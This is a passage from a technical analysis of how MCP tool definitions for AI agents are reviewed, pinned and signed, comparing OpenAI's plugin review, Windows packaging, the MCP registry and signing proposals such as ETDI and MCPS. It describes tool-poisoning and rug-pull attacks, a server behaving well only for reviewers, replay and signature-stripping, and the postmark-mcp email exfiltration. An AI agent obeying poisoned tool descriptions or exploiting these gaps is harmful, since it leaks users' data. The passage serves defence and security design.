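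Belt and Mindgard both recommend that the approval prompt show the old and new configuration side by side, and Mindgard would add the name of whoever made the change. A developer can decide much more easily when shown that one address has changed than when shown the January dialog again. Cursor's rule that even an added space triggers a prompt is simple and hard to evade, but it makes developers review edits that have no effect. A host could avoid this by computing the digest from the entry's values and ignoring the spacing between them.

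Many agents in production run with nobody there to read a prompt. In non-interactive runs, and in sessions that other software starts through Anthropic's developer kit, Claude Code loads a project's servers without asking for approval. An operator can start such a run with the `--strict-mcp-config` option, which makes Claude Code ignore `.mcp.json` and load only the servers the operator passes to it. Re-approval then becomes part of the operator's release process, where a reviewer can compare the new server list with the old one before the agent starts.

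## Platforms and registries that fix tool definitions at review

In Claude Code and Cursor, each developer decides whether to approve a project's servers. A platform can instead review a tool once for all users and keep a copy of the definition it reviewed. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT, and Microsoft is building a related scheme into Windows. The official MCP registry also fixes what publishers submit, but submissions don't include tool definitions.

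### OpenAI's stored copies

OpenAI lists outside tools for ChatGPT and Codex in a shared directory. It now calls the listings plugins, though many developers still call them apps. According to *Upload and submit your plugin*, a publisher must verify its identity and prove that it controls the server's domain. The publisher also supplies five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should decline to act, and a demo account for any server that needs a login.

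OpenAI then scans the server and, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, copies every tool's name, title, description, schemas and annotations, along with the server's general instructions to the model. ChatGPT uses these stored definitions but sends tool calls to the publisher's live server.

The wording has to meet content rules as well. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid promotional words such as "best" or "official" in tool names, and descriptions that try to make the model prefer one plugin over another. Much of the praise in Wang's experiments would break these rules. The guidelines also forbid input fields that collect the whole conversation just in case it is useful, and generic tools that look up operations at runtime and run whichever one the model picks, because reviewers would never see those operations.

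OpenAI's *Submit plugins* describes an earlier rule under which changing even one word of a tool definition meant submitting a new version for review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported rewording one tool description after publication and seeing no change in ChatGPT, even after reinstalling the plugin. jbrodriguez was told that this was expected because ChatGPT was using the reviewed copy.

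OpenAI has since moved to what it calls continuous review. It scans published servers daily, and a publisher can request a scan at any time. The treatment depends on what the scan finds:

- **A deleted tool** disappears from the published list immediately.
- **A new tool** stays unavailable until it passes automated checks.
- **A changed tool** keeps its old definition until the new one passes.

Each tool passes or fails separately, and an unfinished check doesn't count as a pass. The publisher can appeal a finding to OpenAI's review team. If the new definition passes, it goes live without manual approval. The procedure has no step for notifying the people whose agents use the tool.

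OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's code. Publishers can change that code without review, as long as it still matches the published definitions. They must submit a new plugin to move the server to a new domain. The MCP registry is less strict, since a server there can change hosts and keep its name.

### Matching the package on Windows

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that servers would need signed code and could not change their tool definitions at runtime, which would tie the definitions to the installed software. Servers would also have to declare the privileges they need and undergo security testing. The documentation still describes a prerelease product, so the details may change.

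The publisher lists the server's tools in a file that ships with the app. Windows has an on-device registry, from which agents find the servers on that machine, and it checks that the server's live tool list matches the file exactly. Hosts can also read the tools from the file without starting the server. If a publisher rewords a description on the server alone, the server no longer runs in its default mode, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*. (Microsoft's own sample file declares the `listChanged` capability, for announcing changes that the server isn't supposed to make.)

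To change a word of a tool definition properly, the publisher updates the server and the file together and ships a new package. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity* specifies that production releases need a certificate from the company's trusted root programme. A local server's program is in the same package, so new code needs a new package too. This is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, in which the code can change while the definition stays the same.

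But the publisher does the signing, and the registration guides describe no step at which Microsoft reads the new description. A poisoned description that appears in both places would match. Microsoft expected its requirements to prevent attacks such as tool poisoning, but exact matching only prevents the definition from changing after the publisher has packaged it. Stopping a description that was already poisoned by then would depend on the security testing, which the announcement doesn't describe in detail.

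Windows also limits what a packaged server can do. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a proxy that carries all traffic between agents and the servers in the on-device registry. A packaged server runs in a separate Windows session under its own account, where it can reach the internet but needs the user's permission to read their files. However, that permission applies to the host, so every server the host uses shares it. A server added in June could therefore read folders that the user opened to a different server in January.

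Several parties can withdraw a tool. Uninstalling the app removes its server from the registry, and administrators can control which servers each agent may use. Microsoft also intends code signing to make revocation possible. Remote servers must be registered manually, and their code stays on the publisher's machines, so Windows can't lock it in a package. Servers in standalone bundles are hidden from agents unless the user turns on "Reduce protections for agent connectors", a setting Microsoft offers for testing.

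### A permanent record without the tools

The MCP registry, still in preview, has the strictest rule on versions but the least control over tools. Once a version is published, only its status field can change, so to correct even one word the publisher has to submit a new file with a new version string. These files don't contain tool definitions, so the registry has none to review or to serve in place of the live ones. It checks who owns a server's name but leaves code scanning to others, such as package indexes and the catalogues that copy its data.

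The registry tries to parse each version string as a semantic version so that it can mark the newest one as "latest". If it can't parse the string, it always marks that version as the latest. So even though versions are fixed, a badly labelled release could displace a newer one, and a host that installs whatever is latest would get the wrong code.

The maintainers can withdraw a server by setting its status to "deleted", typically for spam, malware or illegal content. The record stays readable, although in extreme cases they may overwrite or erase it. They won't remove a server for having security vulnerabilities, because they want to keep the registry open and leave stricter moderation to other catalogues. A February 2026 change, recorded in a copy of the registry's code on GitCode (2026), lets publishers mark their own versions as deprecated or deleted, but the registry's FAQ still says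 they can't unpublish.

Downstream catalogues might fetch updates about once an hour, so a withdrawal takes time to spread. Changing a server's status also doesn't uninstall it, so an operator who installed the invoice server in January needs some other way to learn that the registry withdrew it in June.

### An edit to `lookup_invoice`

Suppose the publisher of the invoice server lists it with OpenAI and in the MCP registry, as a remote server. In June the publisher adds "use this first for any payment question" to the description of `lookup_invoice`. The same release adds code that sends a copy of every invoice to a second address.

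OpenAI controls the wording most strictly, since it is the only one of the three that reviews a changed sentence before agents receive it. Its next daily scan compares the new description with the stored one. The automated checks ought to hold the update because the sentence seems to break the rule against overly broad triggering. The publisher then sees the held update beside the live definition and can reword the sentence or appeal. Meanwhile, agents continue to use January's description.

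The copying starts as soon as the publisher deploys the code, with no change to the call format or the stored definition. OpenAI's review has therefore stopped only the less harmful part of the release, because the scan compares definitions and would not directly detect a second address. OpenAI's guidelines do forbid hidden side effects, and it may investigate if users complain.

The registry is the loosest of the three. Neither half of the update changes its listing, which still gives the same address. The publisher therefore doesn't need a new version, and a host that connects directly gets the new sentence the next time it fetches the tool list. If the server were a downloadable package, the publisher would have to release a new version to deliver either change, and an operator who stayed on the old version would keep the old tool.

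A stricter registry could also check a server's code through remote attestation, in which protected hardware signs a digest of the software it has loaded. The registry could admit a server only if the digest matched a build it had reviewed, and could repeat the check later. The digest would change if a new build added the second address, but it would also change with every legitimate bug fix, so the registry would have to review every release. Attestation also wouldn't cover outside services that the approved code calls.

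### Delayed fixes

Developers have complained about long waits for review. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a forum thread from when the earlier rule applied, one developer reported waiting almost two months to fix a small interface bug. Another said that getting a first approval took about two and a half months, including a rejection the developer called erroneous. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had slowed publication during a major infrastructure change, and asked people to report any later wait of more than a week. The thread can't show how common these delays were, because people with smooth approvals have little reason to post there.

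The current procedure is less likely to delay security fixes. Most such fixes are in the code, which OpenAI doesn't hold up, although harmful code changes can go live just as fast. A publisher who deletes a dangerous tool can request a scan to remove it. OpenAI also no longer requires publishers to resubmit changes to the small web pages that tools display in ChatGPT (*Widget updates no longer require an update submission*). A fix that needs new wording, such as a warning that `lookup_invoice` no longer covers archived invoices, can still be delayed.

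When a platform holds a definition, the model also keeps the old text while its calls reach new code, the same mismatch seen in the two releases of GitHub's server. A five-minute cache limits the mismatch to five minutes, but a held update can prolong it until the publisher fixes the update or wins an appeal. OpenAI tells publishers to keep old input schemas working in the meantime, and to roll back a release that breaks them. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a reply to a publisher describes teams that keep old tools running for two or three submissions. This avoids broken calls, but the publisher has to maintain several versions of a tool at once.

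### The gatekeeper's power

OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice. A publisher can appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI. The rules also extend well beyond safety. Plugins may sell physical goods but not digital subscriptions. They should also do something that OpenAI's products don't already do, so a new ChatGPT feature could make a competing plugin ineligible for the directory. OpenAI also prohibits plugins that transfer money, so it would probably reject a `pay_invoice` tool even if the tool's definition was accurate.

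There is a good case for removing a tool without notice when it is stealing data, since a warning would give the publisher time to take more. That case doesn't extend to commercial disputes, where a few days' notice would do little harm. Publishers can also avoid the directory by offering a plugin privately through a custom server connection, which doesn't require public review. This is realistic for a supplier whose customers have their own IT departments, but less so for a small publisher who relies on people finding the plugin by search. The MCP registry's maintainers claim much less power over publishers, but as a result vulnerable servers stay in the catalogue.

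### Different tools for different users

MCP lets a server vary its tools with the caller's credentials, so an invoice server could offer `approve_invoice` to managers and hide it from clerks. But OpenAI's review scan signs in with one account, so it can only record the tools available to that account. If it signs in as a manager, a clerk's agent may get a definition for a tool that the server won't let it use. The Windows rule has the same problem, because one fixed list can't exactly match two different live lists.

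Publishers can work within this limit by listing every tool and checking permissions when a call arrives, which they should do anyway. Because ChatGPT uses the scanned copy, a server can't show the scanner a clean definition and send users a poisoned one. It could still behave well only for reviewers, whom it can recognize by the demo account the publisher set up for them. OpenAI accepts servers with a separate address for each customer only from developers it has an established relationship with, and it reviews them using one example address.

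A company can also decide for itself when to accept changes to an app's tools. According to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*, ChatGPT uses a frozen copy of an approved app's tools until an administrator refreshes and republishes it. The public directory's automatic updates don't include this re-approval by the operator. But ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators when an app needs review, so they have to remember to check for changes.

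## Signing tool definitions with ETDI and MCPS

OpenAI's review protects a tool definition only inside OpenAI's own products. If a publisher attaches a signature to the definition, any host that has the publisher's key can check the text, whichever server or catalogue delivered it. MCP has no signature field for tools, but several people have proposed adding one. Two of the proposals are ETDI, a research design from June 2025, and MCPS, a draft that its author has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

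### From JSON text to a checked signature

Digests and signatures work on exact bytes, but JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. After an upgrade, a server might list the fields of `lookup_invoice` in a different order or add line breaks without changing any values. The publisher and the host must therefore agree on one canonical form.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form of JSON that MCPS and other signing schemes use. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard. The scheme sorts keys at every level, removes whitespace between elements, fixes one way of writing numbers and special characters, and encodes the result as UTF-8.

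For `lookup_invoice`, signing and checking would go like this:

1. The publisher chooses which fields to sign, in this case the whole definition.
2. The publisher's software writes those fields in canonical form.
3. It computes a digest of the result, usually with a function called SHA-256.
4. It signs the canonical text with the publisher's private key.
5. The server sends the signature along with the definition when a host requests the tool list.
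6. The host removes the signature, rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature with a public key it already trusts.
7. The host compares the digest with the one it stored when somebody approved the tool.
8. If the digests match, the host gives the definition to the model. If they don't, it holds the tool back and asks for a new decision.

In canonical form, the January definition is a single line:

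```json
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Returns the supplier, amount, due date and payment status of one invoice.","inputSchema":{"additionalProperties":false,"properties":{"invoice_id":{"description":"Invoice number, e.g. INV-20417","type":"string"}},"required":["invoice_id"],"type":"object"},"name":"lookup_invoice"}
```

The host gets this line and the same digest whether the server later sends `name` first or last. If somebody adds "Use this first for any payment question" to the description, the line and its digest change, and the January signature no longer verifies. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for the new text.

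When a publisher signs an update, the new definition passes the signature check but fails the comparison with the approved version. A host that checks only signatures will therefore accept every update the publisher signs, including a rug pull.

The canonical form can also raise false alarms. It preserves the order of lists, so swapping two entries under `required` changes the digest even though the rule is the same. It also doesn't normalize Unicode, so the two encodings of "é", which look identical on screen, produce different digests. Both cases take up some of a reviewer's time but don't hide a change.

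Small software mistakes are more troublesome because they make genuine signatures fail. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript normally writes as `1` and Python as `1.0`. Another draft, *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), describes signatures for a command-line program called Assay. It puts the document type and its length before the canonical text so that nobody can reuse a signature from another kind of document. The rule correctly gives the type's length as 35 bytes, but a later example gives 38. Software that followed the example would produce signatures that other programs reject.

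### Fields a signature can miss

According to its abstract, MCPS signs the "full tool object", but its procedure signs only the name, the description, the input schema and an optional web address for the author. GenMCP, a software library whose data types come from MCP's July schema, lists eight fields for a tool. MCPS leaves five of them unsigned: the title, the icons, the annotations, the output schema and `_meta`, which holds custom data.

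| Change | Digest of the whole definition | Digest under MCPS |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in a different order | Same | Same |
| Sentence added to the description | Different | Different |
| `readOnlyHint` added or removed | Different | Same |
| New title | Different | Same |
| New text in the output schema | Different | Same |
| New key in `_meta` | Different | Same |
| New picture at the same icon address | Same | Same |
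| Server code rewritten | Same | Same |

The annotations are probably the most serious omission. If the publisher signs a `pay_invoice` tool without any annotations, an attacker who controls the server, but not the publisher's key, can add `readOnlyHint: true` without invalidating the signature. A host that skips confirmation for read-only tools could then make payments without asking anyone. MCPS also requires servers to sign each message, which stops an outsider on the network from making this edit, but a compromised server can sign its own messages.

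The output schema describes the result that a tool returns, and it can contain prose. Model Context Protocol recommends output schemas partly because they help models interpret results, so instructions hidden in them may reach the model. A changed title is more likely to mislead the person who approves the tool, since hosts display it as the tool's name. The risk from `_meta` depends on the host. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on annotations, off-the-shelf clients ignore custom keys they don't recognize, but a company that runs both the host and the server may have given such a key real effects.

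*Tool Signing Specification v1* avoids these gaps by signing everything in the definition except the signature. This is the safer design because it will also cover any field that MCP adds later. However, a new icon address fails the comparison just as a new instruction would. A host can make this less annoying by showing the reviewer which field changed, and an operator could set a policy that accepts changes to harmless fields.

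Even this signature does not cover content that a definition only links to. An icon can be a web address, and whoever controls that address can replace the picture. A schema can refer to another schema stored elsewhere on the web. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids hosts from fetching such schemas automatically, though it allows an optional mode that does. An operator who turns that mode on would need to store and pin the fetched schemas too.

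Signing each tool separately also leaves the list as a whole unprotected. A server can remove `lookup_invoice` or add `pay_invoice` without invalidating the signature on any other tool.

### A new version for every change in ETDI

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign a tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and list of required permissions. A published version is supposed never to change. To edit anything, the publisher has to release a new version with a new signature, and the host asks the user to approve it. (A later passage in the paper requires a new version only for changes to permissions and schemas. That would exempt a reworded description, so the stricter rule is the better one to implement.)

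For permissions, the design can use OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access through tokens. A token lists scopes, which are named permissions such as `invoices:read`. An identity provider, a service that verifies identities, issues a token that ties one version of a tool to its scopes. If version 1.1 of `lookup_invoice` also needs `invoices:write`, the old token doesn't cover it, and the approval request shows the user the extra permission.

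Bhatt and colleagues give pseudocode for the host's check. After verifying the signature, the host compares the definition with the one the user approved:

- If the version is newer, the host asks the user to approve it.
- If the version is the same but the content differs, the host logs possible tampering and asks the user again.
- If the version is older, the host logs a warning, and a policy decides whether to allow it.

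Asking the user seems too mild a response when the content has changed under the same version number. The signature is valid, so either the publisher has broken the rule against changing a version or somebody else has the key. An ordinary user cannot tell which. The operator should suspend the tool and contact the publisher.

The pseudocode also has a gap in how it handles older versions. Unless the policy blocks the older version, the function stores it as the approved one without asking anybody. The paper presents the code as simplified, but a developer who copied it would let a server undo a security fix.

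ETDI can also include a digest of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests and responses that its underlying service supports. A change to that contract then requires a new version. But the contract describes only the interface. The paper's example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool that starts uploading financial files from the user's computer while still labeled version 1.0. If the publisher changes only the code, the definition and the contract stay the same, and the signature check passes. Scopes may not help either, because a version of `lookup_invoice` that sends copies of invoices to a second address still needs only `invoices:read`.

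Bhatt and colleagues add a policy engine to limit what an approved tool can do. The engine checks each action against written rules, which could, for instance, allow only the finance department to look up invoices. They acknowledge that somebody would have to certify that hosts and servers send every action through it.

The paper's claim to stop tool poisoning should also be read narrowly, because Bhatt and colleagues use the term for a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one. A signature helps against that, but it doesn't stop a publisher from signing a description that contains hidden instructions for the model. Bhatt and colleagues built a modified version of MCP's Python software development kit to show that the design is feasible, but the paper reports no measurements of speed or of attacks prevented.

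### Passports and origins in MCPS

Sharif's scheme covers clients and servers as well as tools. Each of them gets a passport, a signed credential that ties its public key to one origin (the protocol, host and port of a web address). Services called Trust Authorities issue the passports. Any organisation can run a Trust Authority, and each host decides which ones it trusts.

A tool's author can add an origin to the signed fields. If the author signs `lookup_invoice` for `https://invoices.example.com` and a server at `https://invoices.example.net` offers the same signed definition, the host should warn the user or reject the tool. The second server can't delete the origin, because that would break the signature. An author who wants other people to host the tool can leave the origin out. Companies that route their suppliers' tools through a gateway may have trouble with this check, since the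 host connects to the gateway's address, not the supplier's.

The host also keeps a pin for each combination of server origin and tool name. The pin is the digest of the signed fields, not the author's key, so it still matches if a different trusted key signs the same definition. Sharif separately recommends that hosts be able to pin the keys of Trust Authorities.

The response to a changed digest depends on the trust level, which runs from 0 (no verification) to 4. At levels 1 and 2, the host should by default alert the user and ask for confirmation. At levels 3 and 4, which also require a valid signature on every tool, the host should reject the tool. A legitimate update would stay blocked until someone replaced the pin, and the draft gives no procedure for doing so. An operator who chose level 3 would have to write one, which would in effect be their re-approval process.

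MCPS is a proposal with no official backing so far. In March, the IETF's page for Sharif's first version listed it as an individual draft that no IETF group had taken up. The August version is described as intended for the standards track, but that is Sharif's aim, not an IETF decision. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone replaces it. The August text is still unfinished in places; for example, it gives two different expiry dates. It reports 75 tests of its reference software in Node.js and 53 in Python, but gives no figures for speed or attacks prevented.

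### Which key to trust first

Anybody can create a key and sign a tool with it, so a valid signature from an unknown key proves very little. MCPS therefore keeps passports that servers issue to themselves at level 0, whatever level the passports state. However, a host that follows MCPS pins the first tool digest it receives, a method known as trust on first use. MCP Hangar rejected this automatic pinning as a security risk.

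In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% had readers run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity. They also designed AttestMCP, an extension that certifies servers and authenticates their messages but doesn't sign individual tool definitions. They concede that AttestMCP can't protect a user whose first contact is with a malicious server that never claimed to support the extension.

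A company has better options than an individual user. The accounts agent probably needs tools from only a few suppliers, so the operator can get each supplier's public key during purchasing and confirm it through a second channel, such as a phone call to a known contact. The operator then lists the accepted keys in the host's configuration.

*Tool Signing Specification v1* describes such a list and defines different error codes for a missing signature, a valid signature from an unlisted key and an invalid signature. These cases should be handled differently. A missing signature may only mean that the supplier hasn't adopted signing yet. An unlisted key may belong to a supplier that has replaced its key without telling customers. An invalid signature means the text has changed since it was signed or some software has a bug, and somebody should find out which before the agent uses the tool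 again.

### Lost and stolen keys

If the invoice publisher loses its private key, the old signatures still work, but the publisher can't sign a fix until it creates a new key and convinces every host to accept it. A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign any description and every signature check will pass. The comparison with the approved digest still helps, since the thief's new text won't match it. But the reviewer who then sees the update may approve it quickly because it has a valid signature from a familiar supplier.

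In MCPS, a publisher that replaces a key requests a new passport and includes a digest of the old public key to show which key is being replaced. Anyone who has seen the old public key can compute this digest, so the Trust Authority has to confirm the publisher's identity in some other way before it revokes the old passport.

Revocation works only if hosts check for it. MCPS requires the check at level 4 and leaves it off by default at lower levels. Hosts store the result for five minutes by default. If the stored result has expired and the authority is unreachable, a host at level 4 must reject the passport. This prevents a thief from keeping a revoked key in use by blocking access to the authority, but an outage at the authority can also stop the accounts agent from working. That risk is probably acceptable for a tool that pays invoices, but the operator has to decide whether it is acceptable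 for one that only looks them up.

AttestMCP targets four hours for emergency revocations and 24 hours for ordinary ones. Maloyan and Namiot admit that this would burden an ecosystem that relies on volunteers. An agent can also process many invoices in four hours.

After its signing key is stolen, a publisher may also want hosts to keep accepting the definitions it signed before the theft. Neither MCPS nor *Tool Signing Specification v1* includes the signing date in the signed data, so anyone can alter the date. Even if the date were signed, a thief with the key could sign a definition in June and date it January. The publisher would have to sign all its tool definitions again with a new key, unless an independent party had recorded when it signed the originals.

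### Key roles in TUF and public logs in Sigstore

Software distribution has faced these problems for much longer than MCP has existed. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for delivering software updates, divides the work of signing among several roles so that one stolen key does limited damage:

- The root role determines which keys the other roles may use. Its holders keep their keys offline, and a change can require several of them, such as two out of three.
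- The targets role signs the digests of the released files.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions, so that a server can't combine old and new parts of a release.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

For the invoice server, the "files" would be tool definitions. A thief with the timestamp key could delay hosts from learning of an update but couldn't approve a new description. Someone who stole the targets key could sign a harmful description, but would also need the snapshot and timestamp keys to make hosts accept it as current. After a theft, the root holders could replace the stolen keys without asking each customer to install new ones by hand. Hosts would still need a genuine copy of the first root file, which usually comes with the software.

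TUF would also protect the list of tools, because the snapshot covers all of them together. A small publisher may find four roles excessive for a server with three tools. A platform or catalogue could run most of the roles for its publishers, but this would make it an attractive target for attackers.

Sigstore, a signing service popular with open-source projects, avoids long-lived signing keys. A publisher logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The publisher signs the release with a temporary key and then discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which provides the independent date that MCPS lacks. A host checks that the certificate names the expected account and that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid.

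An attacker who takes over the publisher's login account can still sign through it. But the signature will appear in the public log, where the publisher can notice a release it didn't make, provided someone watches the log. *Tool Signing Specification v1* lists Sigstore certificates and log entries as planned additions for its second version.

### Old definitions with valid signatures

A tool definition's signature stays valid after the publisher releases a better version. Suppose the January version of `lookup_invoice` had an optional `context` field, through which the model sometimes sent confidential parts of a conversation, and the publisher removed the field in March. If an attacker makes the server return the January definition again, its signature will still verify. This is a replay attack, although an operator can cause the same problem by accident when restoring a server from a backup.

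MCPS protects messages against replay by giving each one a random number and a timestamp. A host rejects repeated numbers and messages more than about five minutes old. However, a server can put January's definition into a new message with a new number and the current time. A host that pinned March's definition will detect that the digest has changed, but not that the definition it received is older, because MCPS doesn't sign a version number. A host that connects for the first time has no pin and will accept January's definition.

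ETDI's signed version numbers let a host recognise an older definition if it has already approved a newer one, but they don't help a new host. Under TUF, a host refuses any list with a lower version number than the last one it accepted, and the timestamp expires so quickly that even a new host soon can't use an old list. If an update breaks something, the publisher can release the old text under a new version number.

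### Servers that drop their signatures

During any migration, hosts have to accept some servers that don't sign anything. An attacker can therefore remove a modern server's signatures to make it look like an old one. MCPS defends against outsiders who do this on the network by having both sides sign a digest of the opening messages in which they agreed on their security settings. Each side then checks that the other saw the same messages.

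The July revision of MCP removed the handshake that included those opening messages (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). The August draft of MCPS still depends on them, so this part will have to be redesigned for current clients and servers. Even with the old handshake, an attacker could remove every mention of MCPS in both directions, and neither side would expect the check. A compromised server can also stop offering MCPS. The reliable protection is a host setting that refuses connections below a chosen trust level.

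AttestMCP offers three modes that an operator could use in turn. In permissive mode, the host accepts servers without credentials and shows a warning. In prompt mode, the user has to confirm each one. In strict mode, the host rejects them. In every mode, the host remembers which servers have presented valid credentials and issues a security warning if one of them later connects without any. The same rule would suit signed tools, since a supplier that has signed its definitions for months has little reason to stop.

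For the accounts agent, the operator could start in permissive mode, ask the suppliers to sign, and set a date for switching to strict mode. Maloyan and Namiot worry that if most servers remain unsigned, users will stay in permissive mode and get little benefit. The operator can avoid this by setting the mode separately for each server. It might require the supplier of `pay_invoice` to sign immediately and give the supplier of an exchange-rate lookup tool more time.

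AttestMCP is the only one of these three designs whose main description reports results against attacks. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five servers with three models from 2024. With AttestMCP, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the host had stored the server's certificate, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

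These results are weak evidence about the effect of signatures alone, because AttestMCP also restricts the flow of information between servers. With AttestMCP, attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 8.7% of the time. In a separate comparison, with no mention of credentials, blocking all flow between servers gave the same figure and cut the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. Restricting flow may therefore account for most of the reduction in these attacks. Maloyan and Namiot also assumed that users read authorisation requests carefully, and didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

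### What a valid signature asserts

If the publisher's key is safe, the operator can use a valid signature on `lookup_invoice` to identify who approved those exact bytes and whom to contact about them, and the publisher can't easily deny having released them. The signature doesn't show that a person read the description, because a company's release software may sign every new build automatically, and a generator that holds the key can approve its own output.

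A signed description can also be false or harmful. Sharif warns that implementations should not treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe to run.

An operator can add its own signature to a tool definition that the publisher has signed. After a reviewer has read the definition and tested how the agent responds to it, the operator signs the same bytes with a key that the publisher doesn't have. The host then requires both signatures, so an updated definition can't reach the model until the operator has approved it. This lets the host enforce re-approval of changes to the definition, but not to the code behind it.

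## A validly signed tool that leaked data

A publisher can sign a server's code as well as its tool definitions, but the signed code can include an update that steals data. In September 2025, an update to an email server began copying its users' messages to a stranger. In November 2026, researchers showed that a signed tool could leak data even when the host restricted where the tool could connect.

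### One extra line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its developers had put an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send email through the service. Another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, to npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages. According to The Hacker News (2025), this developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. That version added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own address.

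Koi, the security company that discovered the change, reports that the 15 earlier versions worked as advertised and that nothing else changed in 1.0.16. Postmark gave the same account of the versions and said that it had nothing to do with the package, hadn't published its server on npm before the incident, and that its own service was unaffected. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but that didn't remove it from machines where people had already installed it.

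Koi's account of the package's popularity is less reliable. Koi says the tool had earned developers' trust over time and had 1,500 downloads a week. But going by The Hacker News's dates, all 15 harmless versions came out within about two days, and the package had only 1,643 downloads in total. Koi reached its figure of about 300 affected organisations by assuming that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use, which it admits is a guess. Users probably trusted the package more for Postmark's name and the developer's genuine-looking profile than for any track record.

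### Controls that would have missed the update

Suppose the accounts agent's operator had installed `postmark-mcp` on 16 September so that the agent could email suppliers.

| Control | First installation | Update to 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the tool definitions | Accepts the package | Finds no change |
| Approval of the host's configuration entry | Asks the user once | At most, asks about a new version number |
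| Pinned package version | Accepts the package | Keeps the old version until somebody changes the pin |
| Signature check with the uploader's key | Accepts the package | Accepts the update |
| Signature check with Postmark's key | Rejects the package | Not needed |
| Dialog showing each call | Not yet relevant | Shows only the recipients the model chose |
| List of permitted destinations | Accepts the package | Allows the copied emails |

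The last row holds even though the emails ended up with a stranger, because the server sent both the genuine messages and the copies through Postmark. A rule that let the server contact only Postmark would have let the copies through.

Checking the publisher's identity would have worked best, because it would have kept the package out from the start. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that using the genuine server from GitHub was enough to avoid the attack. But an identity check only works against impostors. If someone inside Postmark had added the same line to the official server, Postmark's signature on it would have been valid.

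Anyone who compared the code of the last two versions would have found the line easily, since the developer hadn't disguised it. Koi's automated monitoring, which the company sells, flagged the release because the package's behaviour had changed. An operator could also have noticed the unfamiliar address in its email logs.

Postmark now publishes an official package, `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`. The prefix is the name of its parent company, and only accounts that ActiveCampaign authorises can publish under it on npm. Postmark says the official server also identifies itself and the connecting client in every request. This makes an agent's emails easier to find in the logs, where the operator can compare the actual recipients with the ones the agent asked for.

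### A leak through a permitted destination

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that were harder to detect. Every release had a valid signature from a publisher whose key the host had pinned, and every tool did its advertised job. One of them disclosed confidential data through a destination that its security policy permitted.

The researchers put a random marker in each protected document and counted a disclosure when a marker reached a destination not allowed to receive that document. They ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence that Meta released in May 2026. It uses controls in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to restrict the files, programs and network destinations available to a tool. The test session had six calls involving personnel, board, finance and public documents.

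With its kernel controls on, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in every trial. But the disclosure through the permitted destination succeeded in all three trials of each of the seven configurations. Three trials are few, but more would probably give the same result, because MCPGuard-Dynamic doesn't check which documents a permitted request contains. Aun and colleagues describe this as a limit of the design, not a bug in Meta's software.

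To test whether the result depended on their own handwritten code, the researchers had a language model generate variants of a simple note-reading tool. They kept the 91 that worked normally and leaked data when there was no defence. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an outside host and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. This split is more useful than the overall figure of 78%, which depends on how many variants of each kind the researchers generated and so is a poor guide to how well such a list would work in practice.

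Vendors acknowledge the same limit. Anthropic warns that the network filter in Claude Code's sandbox restricts which domains a process can contact but doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic. It adds that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` may let data out. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, gives nearly the same warning about its own filter.

### Where a list of destinations helps

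A list of permitted destinations is still worth having. In the earlier example, new code in the invoice server's June release sent a copy of every invoice to a second address. The list would have blocked those copies without anyone reading the code, as long as the second address wasn't on it.

The operator therefore has to control the list. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each server declare the access it needs in a manifest, much as a phone app declares its permissions, and that a separate program enforce the manifest. This gives a reviewer something short to read. But if the host automatically accepts an address that a new version adds to its manifest, the publisher has approved its own change, so any new address should require re-approval.

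Operators also need to check that the restriction applies to the server. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandboxed Bash tool restricts only the commands the agent runs through Bash, a program that runs text commands. MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine unless the user runs all of Claude Code in an isolated environment.

Aun and colleagues had little success finding malicious code before deployment, which would be the simpler approach. An automated code scan flagged only one of their 52 signed releases with hidden code after the code had been disguised. A test that ran each tool three times on decoy data flagged 28. Code review would have caught `postmark-mcp`, but a publisher who expects a review can prepare for it.

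### Germline execution on an invoice and a salary sheet

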